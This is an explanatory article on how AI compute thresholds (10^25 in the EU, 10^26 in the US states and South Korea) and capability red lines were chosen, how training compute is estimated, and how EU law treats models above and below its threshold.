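# Value judgments in AI compute thresholds and capability red lines

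## What compute thresholds and capability red lines are

A compute threshold is an amount of computation written into law. A developer that uses more than that amount to train an AI model takes on legal duties, which may include notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or publishing its safety procedures. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea set theirs at 10^26, ten times as high. A capability red line is a stated ability of an AI system, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, that should trigger stronger safeguards, a halt or a ban. Several AI companies have written red lines into their own safety policies, and some governments now require the largest developers to have such a policy.

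Compute thresholds and capability red lines both turn a broad worry about advanced AI into a specific limit that a model either crosses or doesn't. Engineers can settle some questions about these limits, such as how many operations a training run took or whether a model can complete a given task. Other questions depend on how much danger people will accept and what they would give up to reduce it. Arguments about thresholds usually mix the two kinds of question.

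### Training and how to count it

The models these laws cover are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. The developer feeds the model text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Over trillions of tokens, the predictions get much better. Developers call this long first stage pre-training. Shorter stages, such as fine-tuning on narrower data, usually follow and adapt the model to particular uses.

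Training an AI model consists of arithmetic, nearly all of it multiplication and addition. A single calculation on numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The abbreviation causes confusion because chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. One such chip would need about a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold, which is why developers run thousands of chips at once.

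Nobody counts the operations one by one. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, recommend a standard shortcut for most cases:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, and each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2 operations. The backward pass computes how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations, adding another 4. The formula counts only active parameters because some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. If a model has a trillion parameters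 and uses a twentieth of them at a time, N is 50 billion.

Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The shortcut ignores some of the work in the model's attention layers, which relate each token to the others around it and need more computation as texts get longer. Most of Llama's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5 percent used texts of 131,000. A detailed count that allows for this comes to 4.06 × 10^25, so the shortcut's estimate is about 6 percent too low. Compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they reached. According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods agree to within a factor of two even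 when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs.

Llama 3.1 405B is well above the EU's threshold and well below California's at either 3.8 × 10^25 or 4.06 × 10^25 operations. But for a model estimated at 9.8 × 10^25 with the shortcut, a 6 percent error would determine whether California's duties apply. The total can also change depending on which stages of development the rules count.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

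Training compute is an input to AI development, and lawmakers care about it because it tends to come with greater risk. According to Heim and Koessler, more compute tends to lower a model's loss, the technical measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, which tend to bring greater risk. These relationships are not exact. Some abilities appear in jumps as models grow, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

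A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, so someone has to test the model to find out whether it meets the threshold. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI described one such ability as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A capability red line is a capability threshold with a consequence attached.

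A risk threshold is a limit on the combined probability and severity of harm. A hypothetical example is "no more than one chance in 100,000 per year that this model contributes to an incident that kills more than 50 people". The same capability can carry very different risks, depending largely on how many people want to misuse the model, how well institutions cope with an attack, and whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers. A model could therefore cross a capability threshold but stay under a risk threshold, for instance because its developer lets only a few vetted laboratories use it.

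Full risk thresholds are rare in AI law, and other definitions are easily mistaken for them. California's statute defines a catastrophic risk partly by severity. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage to property. The statute gives no number for probability, only the words "foreseeable and material". The definition therefore doesn't settle whether a model with a one in 10,000 chance of causing such an incident poses a catastrophic risk.

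The three also become available at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but a capability test requires a model to test, and a risk estimate requires a forecast of what attackers and defenders will do. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute first, to find the models that deserve a closer look, and then capability thresholds, to decide which safeguards a model needs.

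### One law, two thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, follows this order. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The count exceeds 10^26, so the model is a "frontier model" under the Act, whether or not anyone has shown that it is dangerous. If the company also has enough revenue, it must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its own thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results.

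Suppose the company has chosen as its threshold the ability to guide someone with an undergraduate degree in biology through making a known pathogen. If tests show that the model falls short of this, the company's ordinary safeguards stay in place. If the model reaches the threshold, the framework might call for tighter security around the model's parameters and for filters on biological questions. The company must review the results and the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides whether to release the model or use it extensively in-house. When it releases the model, it must publish a summary of the assessment.

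Now suppose the same company trains a second model with 9 × 10^25 operations that is just as good at biology. The Act does not require the company to test it, because it falls below the compute threshold. The legislature anticipated this problem, finding that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The opposite mistake is less serious. The developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has to assess it even if it is very poor at biology, but the result then gives no reason to add safeguards against biological misuse.

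The two thresholds also have different authors. The legislature fixed the compute figure, and it left the capability thresholds to the companies.

### The thresholds in December 2026

The legal effect of a compute threshold varies by jurisdiction. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore belongs to the class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which carries extra duties. The provider can rebut this presumption by showing that its model does not belong in the class. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the class on other grounds, such as its number of users.

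In the three American states, a general-purpose model qualifies as a frontier model on its compute count alone. The definitions in California's Act, the amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match almost word for word.

In South Korea, a system falls under the law only if it meets three conditions, one of which is being trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, it must also apply cutting-edge technology and be likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights.

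| Law | Number of operations | What it triggers | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | More than 10^25 | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Public report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a safety framework and risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
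| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more, plus two other conditions | Risk assessment and mitigation over the system's whole life, a risk-management system, results to the science ministry | 22 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
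| *History:* US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and safety tests | 30 October 2023; revoked January 2025 |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. South Korea's law is in force, but the ministry will generally hold off on investigations and fines during a grace period of at least a year, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an International Trade Administration guide for American exporters.

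Executive Order 14110 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, and the state laws use its main figure, 10^26. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that a later federal order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models without a compute figure and left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. The firm also says that only a handful of models have exceeded 10^26 so far, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

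### Telling a value judgment from a question of fact

A choice is a value judgment if people who agree on all the facts could still reasonably disagree about it. Setting a speed limit is a simple example.

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to lower the speed limit on one kilometre of road from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour. Ten thousand cars use the road each day. The stretch takes 72 seconds at the old limit and 120 at the new one, so the change would add about 48,700 hours a year to drivers' total travel time. Suppose also that good crash data show the lower limit would prevent one death every five years. Two councillors accept all these figures. One votes for the change because a 48-second delay for each driver is trivial when a life is at stake. The other votes against it because the town could make any road safer by slowing it down, and hardly anyone wants a limit of 30 everywhere.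 More crash data would not change either vote. The councillors disagree about how to weigh one death against many small delays, so the choice between 30 and 50 is a value judgment.

The dispute would be different if the first councillor expected drivers to obey the new signs and the second expected drivers to ignore them. The two would then disagree about a fact, and a month's trial with a speed camera could settle it. Real councils tend to have both arguments at once, often without noticing the difference.

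Facts still narrow the options in a value judgment. For practically everyone, they rule out limits of 120 and 5 on that road. Some of the remaining choice is a matter of convenience, such as preferring 30 to 31 because it is easier to remember. Enforcing the limit also involves values. If the camera can be wrong by 3 kilometres an hour and it shows 32, the driver may or may not have broken the law. Whether to send a fine depends on whether the town thinks it is worse to punish a few careful drivers or to let a few fast ones off.

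Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a figure that regulators in the EU and California have no reason to dispute. The EU's threshold covers a model of that size, and California's does not. The two thresholds carry different duties, and the people who set them may have held different beliefs about what such a model could do, so the gap alone doesn't show that Europeans and Californians weigh safety differently.

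## How 10^25 and 10^26 were chosen

President Biden signed the executive order containing the 10^26 threshold on 30 October 2023, and EU negotiators agreed to 10^25 on 9 December. The most capable public model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), in Time magazine, reported an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of 10^26 operations. That is about 2 × 10^25, or twice the European threshold. American officials and lawmakers gave some reasons for their threshold, but less is on record about the reasons for the European one.

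### Proposals before the executive order

Calls to regulate AI by the size of the training run began before there was an agreed number. In April 2023 Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, suggested to a Senate committee that the government use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report large training runs. In May, OpenAI proposed a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold" as a starting point for governing far more powerful systems. Microsoft suggested the same month that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists the OpenAI and Microsoft proposals among the forerunners of the order. By September the White House was also planning to make cloud companies report on customers who use their computers to build powerful models, according to Semafor's *White House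 could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers*. OpenAI and RAND had both advocated such rules.

The number 10^26 appeared in print that July in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), whose 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. An appendix listed several ways a law might identify dangerous models before anyone trained them. The simplest was to cover every broadly capable model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". The authors said they had no definite recommendation.

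Anderljung and colleagues used the number again when they suggested that models trained with fewer than "(say) 1E26 FLOP" could have a blanket exemption from the law at first, so that small companies and academics would know the rules did not apply to them. They estimated in a footnote that a run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone. Few organisations could pay that much, which may have been part of the number's appeal, but they did not say that they chose it for its cost.

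Another of their options started from models that developers had already tested. If testing shows that a model lacks dangerous abilities, a regulator can assume that weaker models lack them too, and regulate only models that go beyond it. But Anderljung and colleagues noted that a new model might use less compute than the tested one and still be more dangerous, because its developer had better data or a better algorithm. The regulator would have to judge which differences matter. A compute threshold just above the largest existing model is a crude version of the same idea, and is close to the reasoning a White House official gave for the executive order.

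### The executive order of October 2023

The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models were dangerous enough that their developers had to report on them. It used 10^26 as a stopgap until that definition was ready. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Henshall that experts did not yet know how to write a better definition.

Scharre recalled an official saying, at a briefing before the order came out, that the administration had set the number to leave out current models but probably catch the next generation. This account is second-hand, but it fits the figures. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train AI models had been doubling every six months. At that rate a fivefold increase takes about 14 months, so the White House could expect a successor to GPT-4 to cross the line fairly soon. But in September 2024, a year and a half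 after GPT-4's release, no publicly available model had reached 10^26, although some companies had probably begun building one, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*.

The official's reason explains why the threshold was set above GPT-4, but not why it was set at 10^26. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would also have excluded GPT-4, and would have covered its successors a few months sooner than a threshold of 10^26. A threshold of 2 × 10^26 would have covered them six months later. The drafters may have chosen the first power of ten above the training compute of the largest known model.

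They may also have taken the number from Anderljung and colleagues, whose paper had been public for almost four months. The match is only suggestive, because anyone who wanted a round number above GPT-4's training compute could have arrived at 10^26 independently.

RAND's part in the drafting is better documented, though much of the detail comes from a critic, Senator Ted Cruz. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, asked RAND to explain its role. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4 of the order, which contains the compute thresholds. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also wrote that the order adopted all six recommendations in *Preparing the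 Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott's (2023) testimony to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before the signing.

In the letter, Cruz is openly hostile and treats the order as a plan to control what Americans can say online. His claim about the drafting rests on Politico's reporting, not on his view of the motive. Even if RAND wrote most of section 4, Cruz does not say that RAND chose 10^26, or how anyone there might have arrived at it.

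### The lower figure for biological models

The order set a separate threshold, a thousandth of the general figure, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* that this put biological models under closer oversight than general-purpose ones.

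Biological models were much smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold of 10^26 would have missed them all. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified one model above the biological threshold of 10^23, the 2023 protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B. It exceeded that threshold by a factor of six, but would have needed about 170 times as much compute to reach 10^26. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the biological threshold. Training compute in the field had grown by a factor of eight to ten a year on average, so their developers could expect to reach the threshold with new models within about a year.

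The White House therefore treated the two fields differently, putting the general threshold above every known model and the biological one at a level that at least one model had already passed. This approach cannot have come from *Frontier AI Regulation*, in which Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models out of their definition of frontier AI and suggested more targeted rules for those that could help someone design toxic compounds or more virulent pathogens.

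A lower threshold for biological models makes sense if a protein model can be dangerous at a size where a chatbot is harmless. Tests could in principle show whether this is true. But believing that biological models are riskier for their size does not imply that their threshold should be exactly a thousand times lower. It remains unclear why the drafters chose 10^23 rather than, say, 3 × 10^22.

### The EU negotiations

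The EU's 10^25 threshold came out of a dispute over whether the AI Act should regulate general-purpose models at all. The European Parliament wanted the same duties for every foundation model, meaning a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Some national governments, including those of France, Germany and Italy, opposed any rules for foundation models in the Act, and the talks stalled in November 2023. *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023), which the law firm Gibson Dunn wrote within a week of the deal, describes the outcome as a compromise between these positions.

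The compromise used two tiers, as the European Commission had proposed. Providers of general-purpose models would have basic duties, such as disclosing information about their training data and respecting copyright. Only providers of models with systemic risk would have heavier duties. Parliament got rules for general-purpose models in the Act, and the governments that had opposed such rules kept most models out of the heavier tier.

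The negotiators used a presumption based on compute to sort models between the law's two tiers. Where they set the threshold affected how much each side got. At 10^22, a great many developers would have had the heavier duties, and the result would have looked more like Parliament's proposal. At 10^27, no existing model would have been in the upper tier, and the three governments would have had most of what they wanted. At 10^25, the upper tier initially contained one or two models already in use.

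Gibson Dunn explains that the negotiators treated compute as a sign of a model's capabilities and of how much data it was trained on. That is a reason to use compute, but it would support 10^24 or 10^26 as well as it supports 10^25. The firm does not say who proposed 10^25 or which other figures the negotiators considered.

Almost immediately, on 10 December, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina who was outside the talks, called the threshold too high in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023). Hacker knew of only one model that was certainly above it, GPT-4, though Google's Gemini was potentially another and there were perhaps one or two more. Hacker wanted a threshold of 10^24, which would also have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. In Hacker's view, these models already posed safety and cybersecurity risks that the law could not leave to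 their developers.

Hacker used a third, lower number to address a different worry. For capable models at around 10^23, Hacker recommended a ban on releasing the model for anyone to download, because users can strip the safety features from their own copy. A company can still correct or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

### The models near each line

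The table gives the position of the main models when the two figures appeared. The compute figures are outside estimates.

| Model | Estimated training compute | EU threshold | Threshold in the US order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10^25 | Above | Below 10^26 | Henshall, citing Epoch AI |
| Gemini | Possibly above 10^25 | Possibly above | Below 10^26 | Hacker; ABC News |
| GPT-3.5, Claude, Bard | Between 10^24 and 10^25 | Below | Below 10^26 | Hacker |
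| xTrimoPGLM-100B | About 6 × 10^23 | Below | Above 10^23 (biological) | Epoch AI |

10^25 and 10^26 are the powers of ten on either side of GPT-4's training compute. Lawmakers who wanted a round number near the frontier had to decide whether the duties should begin with the best existing model or with the next generation. Better estimates of GPT-4's compute would not have settled that. The EU chose the lower threshold, even though it demanded more of developers than the American order, which mainly required reports.

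None of the explanations from the White House official, Gibson Dunn or Hacker bases a number on a measured level of harm. Such a measurement would have been very hard to make in 2023, because researchers need examples of both dangerous and non-dangerous models to find the amount of compute at which models become dangerous. According to Anderljung and colleagues, no broadly capable model yet appeared to have abilities dangerous enough to justify the regulation they had in mind. There was also no rigorous way to predict whether a planned model would have such abilities. Hacker disagreed about the risk from existing models, but offered no measurement that tied it to 10^24.

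The drafters knew roughly how large the leading models were and how fast training runs were growing, and research had linked more compute to broader and stronger capabilities. This evidence helped them predict which models a given threshold would cover. They had much less evidence about how dangerous those models would be.

### The cost of reaching each threshold

In March 2024 Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, converted both thresholds into money. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, started from Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second when it uses a low-precision number format. Clark assumed that a developer would achieve 40 percent of that speed and pay $2 an hour for each chip. For 10^26 operations the calculation runs as follows:

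2 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^14 operations per second

8 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18 operations per hour

10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours

34.7 million × $2 ≈ $69 million

A company with 10,000 of these chips would need about 145 days. Real training runs have bugs and hardware failures, so Clark multiplied the cost by 1.5 and got $104 million. A run of 10^25 operations would cost a tenth as much, or $10.4 million.

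The result depends on the assumptions. Clark repeated the calculation for Nvidia's older A100 chip, assuming 60 percent of peak speed and 80 cents an hour, and got $119 million for 10^26 before any allowance for failures. The allowance used for the H100 would raise that to almost $180 million. Clark's estimates are still in the same range as the roughly $100 million that Anderljung and colleagues gave the year before.

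Clark inferred that the two thresholds would apply to very different numbers of companies, because very few had probably spent $100 million on a single training run but many had spent more than $10 million. Clark guessed that the French company Mistral had spent more than $10 million training its Mistral Large model, and predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected when it drafted the law.

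The prediction is hard to check because Clark didn't say how many companies the EU had expected. Hacker's list of models above 10^25, a rough guide to what an informed observer could see at the time of the deal, had perhaps four entries. Spending is also an imperfect guide to compute, since a company that pays more for its chips or runs them less efficiently can spend well over $10 million and stay below 10^25. But the main point doesn't depend on Mistral. At Clark's prices, reaching the European threshold cost about $94 million less than reaching the American one, so many more companies could afford to reach it.

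### How 10^26 passed into state law

In February 2024, a few months after the US executive order, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models. It covered models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", the same words the executive order had used. Integer operations are calculations with whole numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* quotes both texts.

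The legislature later added a second condition, that the compute had to cost more than $100 million. Clark estimated that a run of 10^26 operations with no failures would have cost $69 million, enough to meet the compute condition but not the cost condition. As chips became cheaper, more models would have crossed 10^26 without costing $100 million. The final bill also covered fine-tuned versions of these models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

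Wiener defended the compute figure in a letter to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's leading opponents. Wiener wrote that developers had tested the existing public models for very hazardous abilities, and that a threshold of 10^26 was a clear way to exempt many models that "lack the ability to cause critical harm". Of the reasons ABC News reported for the figure, this comes closest to an argument from evidence of harm. It has the same form as the blanket exemption in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Wiener claimed only that the models then available, all below 10^26, had not shown such abilities, not that models become dangerous at that threshold.

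The argument supports a threshold above the models that developers had tested, but it doesn't establish how far above. If the largest tested model had used 4 × 10^25 operations, for instance, the tests would have revealed little about a future model that used 9 × 10^25, yet SB 1047 would have exempted both.

Opponents called the figure arbitrary. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model of that size. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face was milder, saying that the measure had emerged in "good faith" before Biden's order but was already becoming obsolete as developers did more with smaller models. The criticism is fair about the exact number, since the reasons its defenders gave fit a range of values. That range was less arbitrary, because the White House wanted to exclude existing models and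 cover their successors, which ruled out both 10^24 and 10^28.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but their 10^26 threshold is still in use. SB 53, California's second attempt, kept it but dropped the $100 million condition on training costs and based its heavier duties on the developer's revenue instead. New York, Illinois and South Korea also use 10^26.

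In October 2023 the 10^26 threshold was above the training compute of every known model, but by 2026 a handful of models had passed it, according to Crowell & Moring. State legislatures kept the number, even though the reason Scharre heard for it at the White House briefing, to leave out every current model, no longer applied.

The federal government's voluntary scheme, which President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026, relies on tests of what a model can do instead of returning to the 10^26 threshold. Just Security reported that the National Security Agency and other agencies are to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls this a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's order. A benchmark measures ability more directly than a count of operations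 does, but the government still has to decide which score is high enough. Because the process is classified, outsiders may find it harder to learn how the government chose that score than how the White House chose 10^26.

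## Why the law uses a fixed number

A legislature could regulate dangerous AI models without choosing a number. It could require safety tests for "any model that poses a serious risk to the public" and let a regulator or a court decide which models those are. Lawyers call an open instruction like this a standard, and a precise one such as "more than 10^25 operations" a rule. In traffic law, a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a ban on careless driving is a standard.

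### Working out the law before or after the act

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow explained the difference as one of timing. With a rule, lawmakers work out what the law requires before anyone acts. With a standard, a court or regulator works it out afterwards, for the case at hand. The choice therefore affects who does this work and how often.

Rules usually cost more to write than standards, because lawmakers have to study the problem first. But standards cost more to use, because everyone they might apply to has to predict what an official will decide, often with paid advice, and the official then has to examine each case. Which is cheaper overall depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose that finding a good threshold takes €3 million of research, and that reviewing one model without a threshold costs its developer €200,000 and the regulator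 €100,000. The threshold pays for itself after ten models. If only four models ever needed a review, the standard would be cheaper.

A fixed number helps developers of smaller models, who need to know whether the law applies to them. The case for a standard seems stronger if we consider only the few companies that train models near the frontier. The European Commission uses 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Under a standard, every developer between 10^23 and 10^25 would have to find out whether its model was risky enough for the heavier duties. With a number, it can multiply parameters by training tokens by six and usually have its answer. A number also saves work for the regulator. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit evaluating models had 36 staff.

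Kaplow's second argument is that people are more likely to do what a law requires if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. Early notice is especially useful for AI models because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If a court ruled after an accident that the developer should have run more tests, the ruling would come too late. A regulator could instead apply a standard before release, but then every developer unsure whether it met the standard would have to wait for the regulator's decision.

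A fixed number also leaves officials little discretion. They can't excuse a national favourite or single out an unpopular foreign company if both have trained models with 3 × 10^25 operations. An official who decided case by case could consider more of the facts, but would face lobbying over each model.

### Mistakes near the line

A strict compute rule can miss a dangerous model just below the line (underinclusive) or cover a harmless one just above it (overinclusive). It treats companies that use the same amount of compute alike, even if their models pose different levels of danger.

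Kaplow argued that many of the mistakes people blame on rules come from simplicity, which is separate from the choice between rules and standards because a rule can be as detailed as lawmakers want. President Biden's executive order was slightly more detailed than the EU's presumption, with one number for general models and another for biological ones. Lawmakers could add further numbers for the quality of the data or the type of model. Each addition might correct some mistakes, but it would take more research to write and more effort to apply. South Korea's law adds standards to its number, such as likely significant effects on fundamental rights, so someone must still judge the case of each developer above 10^26.

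### Is the figure arbitrary?

Opponents of California's SB 1047 called its threshold arbitrary, and some lawyers have made a similar complaint about the EU's. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn write in *Beyond FLOPs* that the EU and the United States chose different thresholds "without elaborating on the rationale".

Nobody can explain why the EU chose 10^25 over 1.1 × 10^25, but this is a weak objection because the law needs some number. A speed limit of 30 rather than 31 is just as hard to explain, yet 30 falls within a range that reasonable people can defend.

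The objection is more serious if the whole range is wrong. The EU's threshold is supposed to identify models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. In 2023, a threshold of 10^21 would have failed to do this, because it would have included models trained with a hundredth of the compute that the Commission now associates with general-purpose models. A threshold of 10^28 would have covered no models. Between these extremes, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 all had informed supporters. The choice among these three decided which companies had duties, so it was not arbitrary in the way that the choice of the last decimal place was. The supporters' reasons partly reflected how they weighed missed dangers against needless burdens.

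The range of defensible thresholds can also change. Since the negotiations, some models have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, over ten times the EU's threshold. In May 2026, the European Commission's web page for developers, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, described the threshold as "currently under review".

The user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act has a published derivation, which the 10^25 threshold lacks. The Act regulates online platforms and search engines, and its heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That is about a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission has to adjust the figure to keep it at a tenth if the population changes by 5 percent or more.

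But the derivation doesn't explain why the share should be a tenth. Eight percent would give a threshold of about 36 million users and 12 percent about 54 million, and no study of platforms could show that harm begins at exactly 45 million. Still, tying the figure to population makes clear that the threshold is meant to cover services that reach a large part of the public, and it gives the Commission a formula for updating the figure. The AI Act is meant to cover highly capable models, but the amount of compute needed for a given capability changes as training methods improve.

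User numbers have their own drawback, because they are available much later than an estimate of training compute. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), but it could do so only once ChatGPT had enough users.

### Above 10^25: the provider has to make the case

The AI Act combines a fixed number with a broader standard. Under Article 51, as reproduced in *CHAPTER V* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Evaluators are supposed to judge this with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have such capabilities unless its provider, usually the developer, proves otherwise, so the Commission doesn't have to prove them for each model.

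Article 52 sets out the procedure. Suppose a company plans to train a model with 50 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The company settles the plan on 1 March and trains the model at a steady rate for 60 days, starting on 15 March. The Commission expects an estimate of training compute before a large run starts, so the company should know by 1 March that the model will pass 10^25 operations. Under *Article 52*, which the European Commission reproduces online, the company must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most. The deadline is therefore 15 March, although the model won't reach that total until about 4 May.

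When the company sends its notice, it can argue that the model, "exceptionally", doesn't present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. One way is to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. But in March the company has no finished model to test, so it can offer only forecasts, perhaps based on smaller models of the same design. The Commission has said it may consider evidence that arrives later, so the company could send test results in May.

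Safety measures generally don't count as a rebuttal. A company can't get a model out of the class by showing that its filters block questions about pathogens, because the law requires companies with models in the class to assess and reduce such risks. The Commission reasons that safeguards "do not change the fact that the model presents (acceptable) systemic risk". A model in the class is therefore not necessarily too dangerous to sell.

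Suppose the Commission answers on 1 September. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end when the company learns of the decision, according to the Commission's answers to common questions about its guidelines. If it rejects them, the duties have applied since the model met the threshold in May. Either way, the company had to comply throughout the summer, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

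If the evidence is too thin to show whether the model is as capable as the leading ones, the company loses. The Commission must reject a provider's arguments if they are not "sufficiently substantiated" and the provider has failed to show that its model presents no systemic risks. One reason is that the developer has the model, the training records and the engineers, so it can usually produce evidence more easily than a small public office can. The Commission has also said, in a passage that Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quote, that the capabilities of models above the threshold "are not yet well enough understood". That is a better reason for a presumption than for a flat rule, because a presumption can be rebutted once someone understands a particular model.

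The same reasoning helps some providers in 2026. The company's model has less than an eighth of the compute of any model above 10^26, and the Act compares it with the most advanced models, which have become more capable since 2023. Its rebuttal should therefore be easier to make than it would have been then. But the company still has to prove that its model lacks a capability. People who think missing a dangerous model is worse than burdening a harmless one will accept this requirement more readily.

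### Below 10^25: the Commission has to act

A provider whose model stays under the threshold does not have to notify the Commission or show that the model is safe enough to stay outside the class. The Commission can still designate the model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the class. It can do this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's number of parameters, data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users.

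Below the threshold, the burden of proof is on the Commission. Two models might have the same ambiguous test results, but one was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations and the other with 9 × 10^24. The first stays in the class because its provider can't prove that it doesn't belong there. The second stays out unless the Commission finds enough evidence to put it in. For models near the threshold, the number therefore matters most when nobody knows how capable they are. If conclusive evidence showed that both models were harmless, or that both were as capable as the leading ones, the Act would provide a way to treat them alike.

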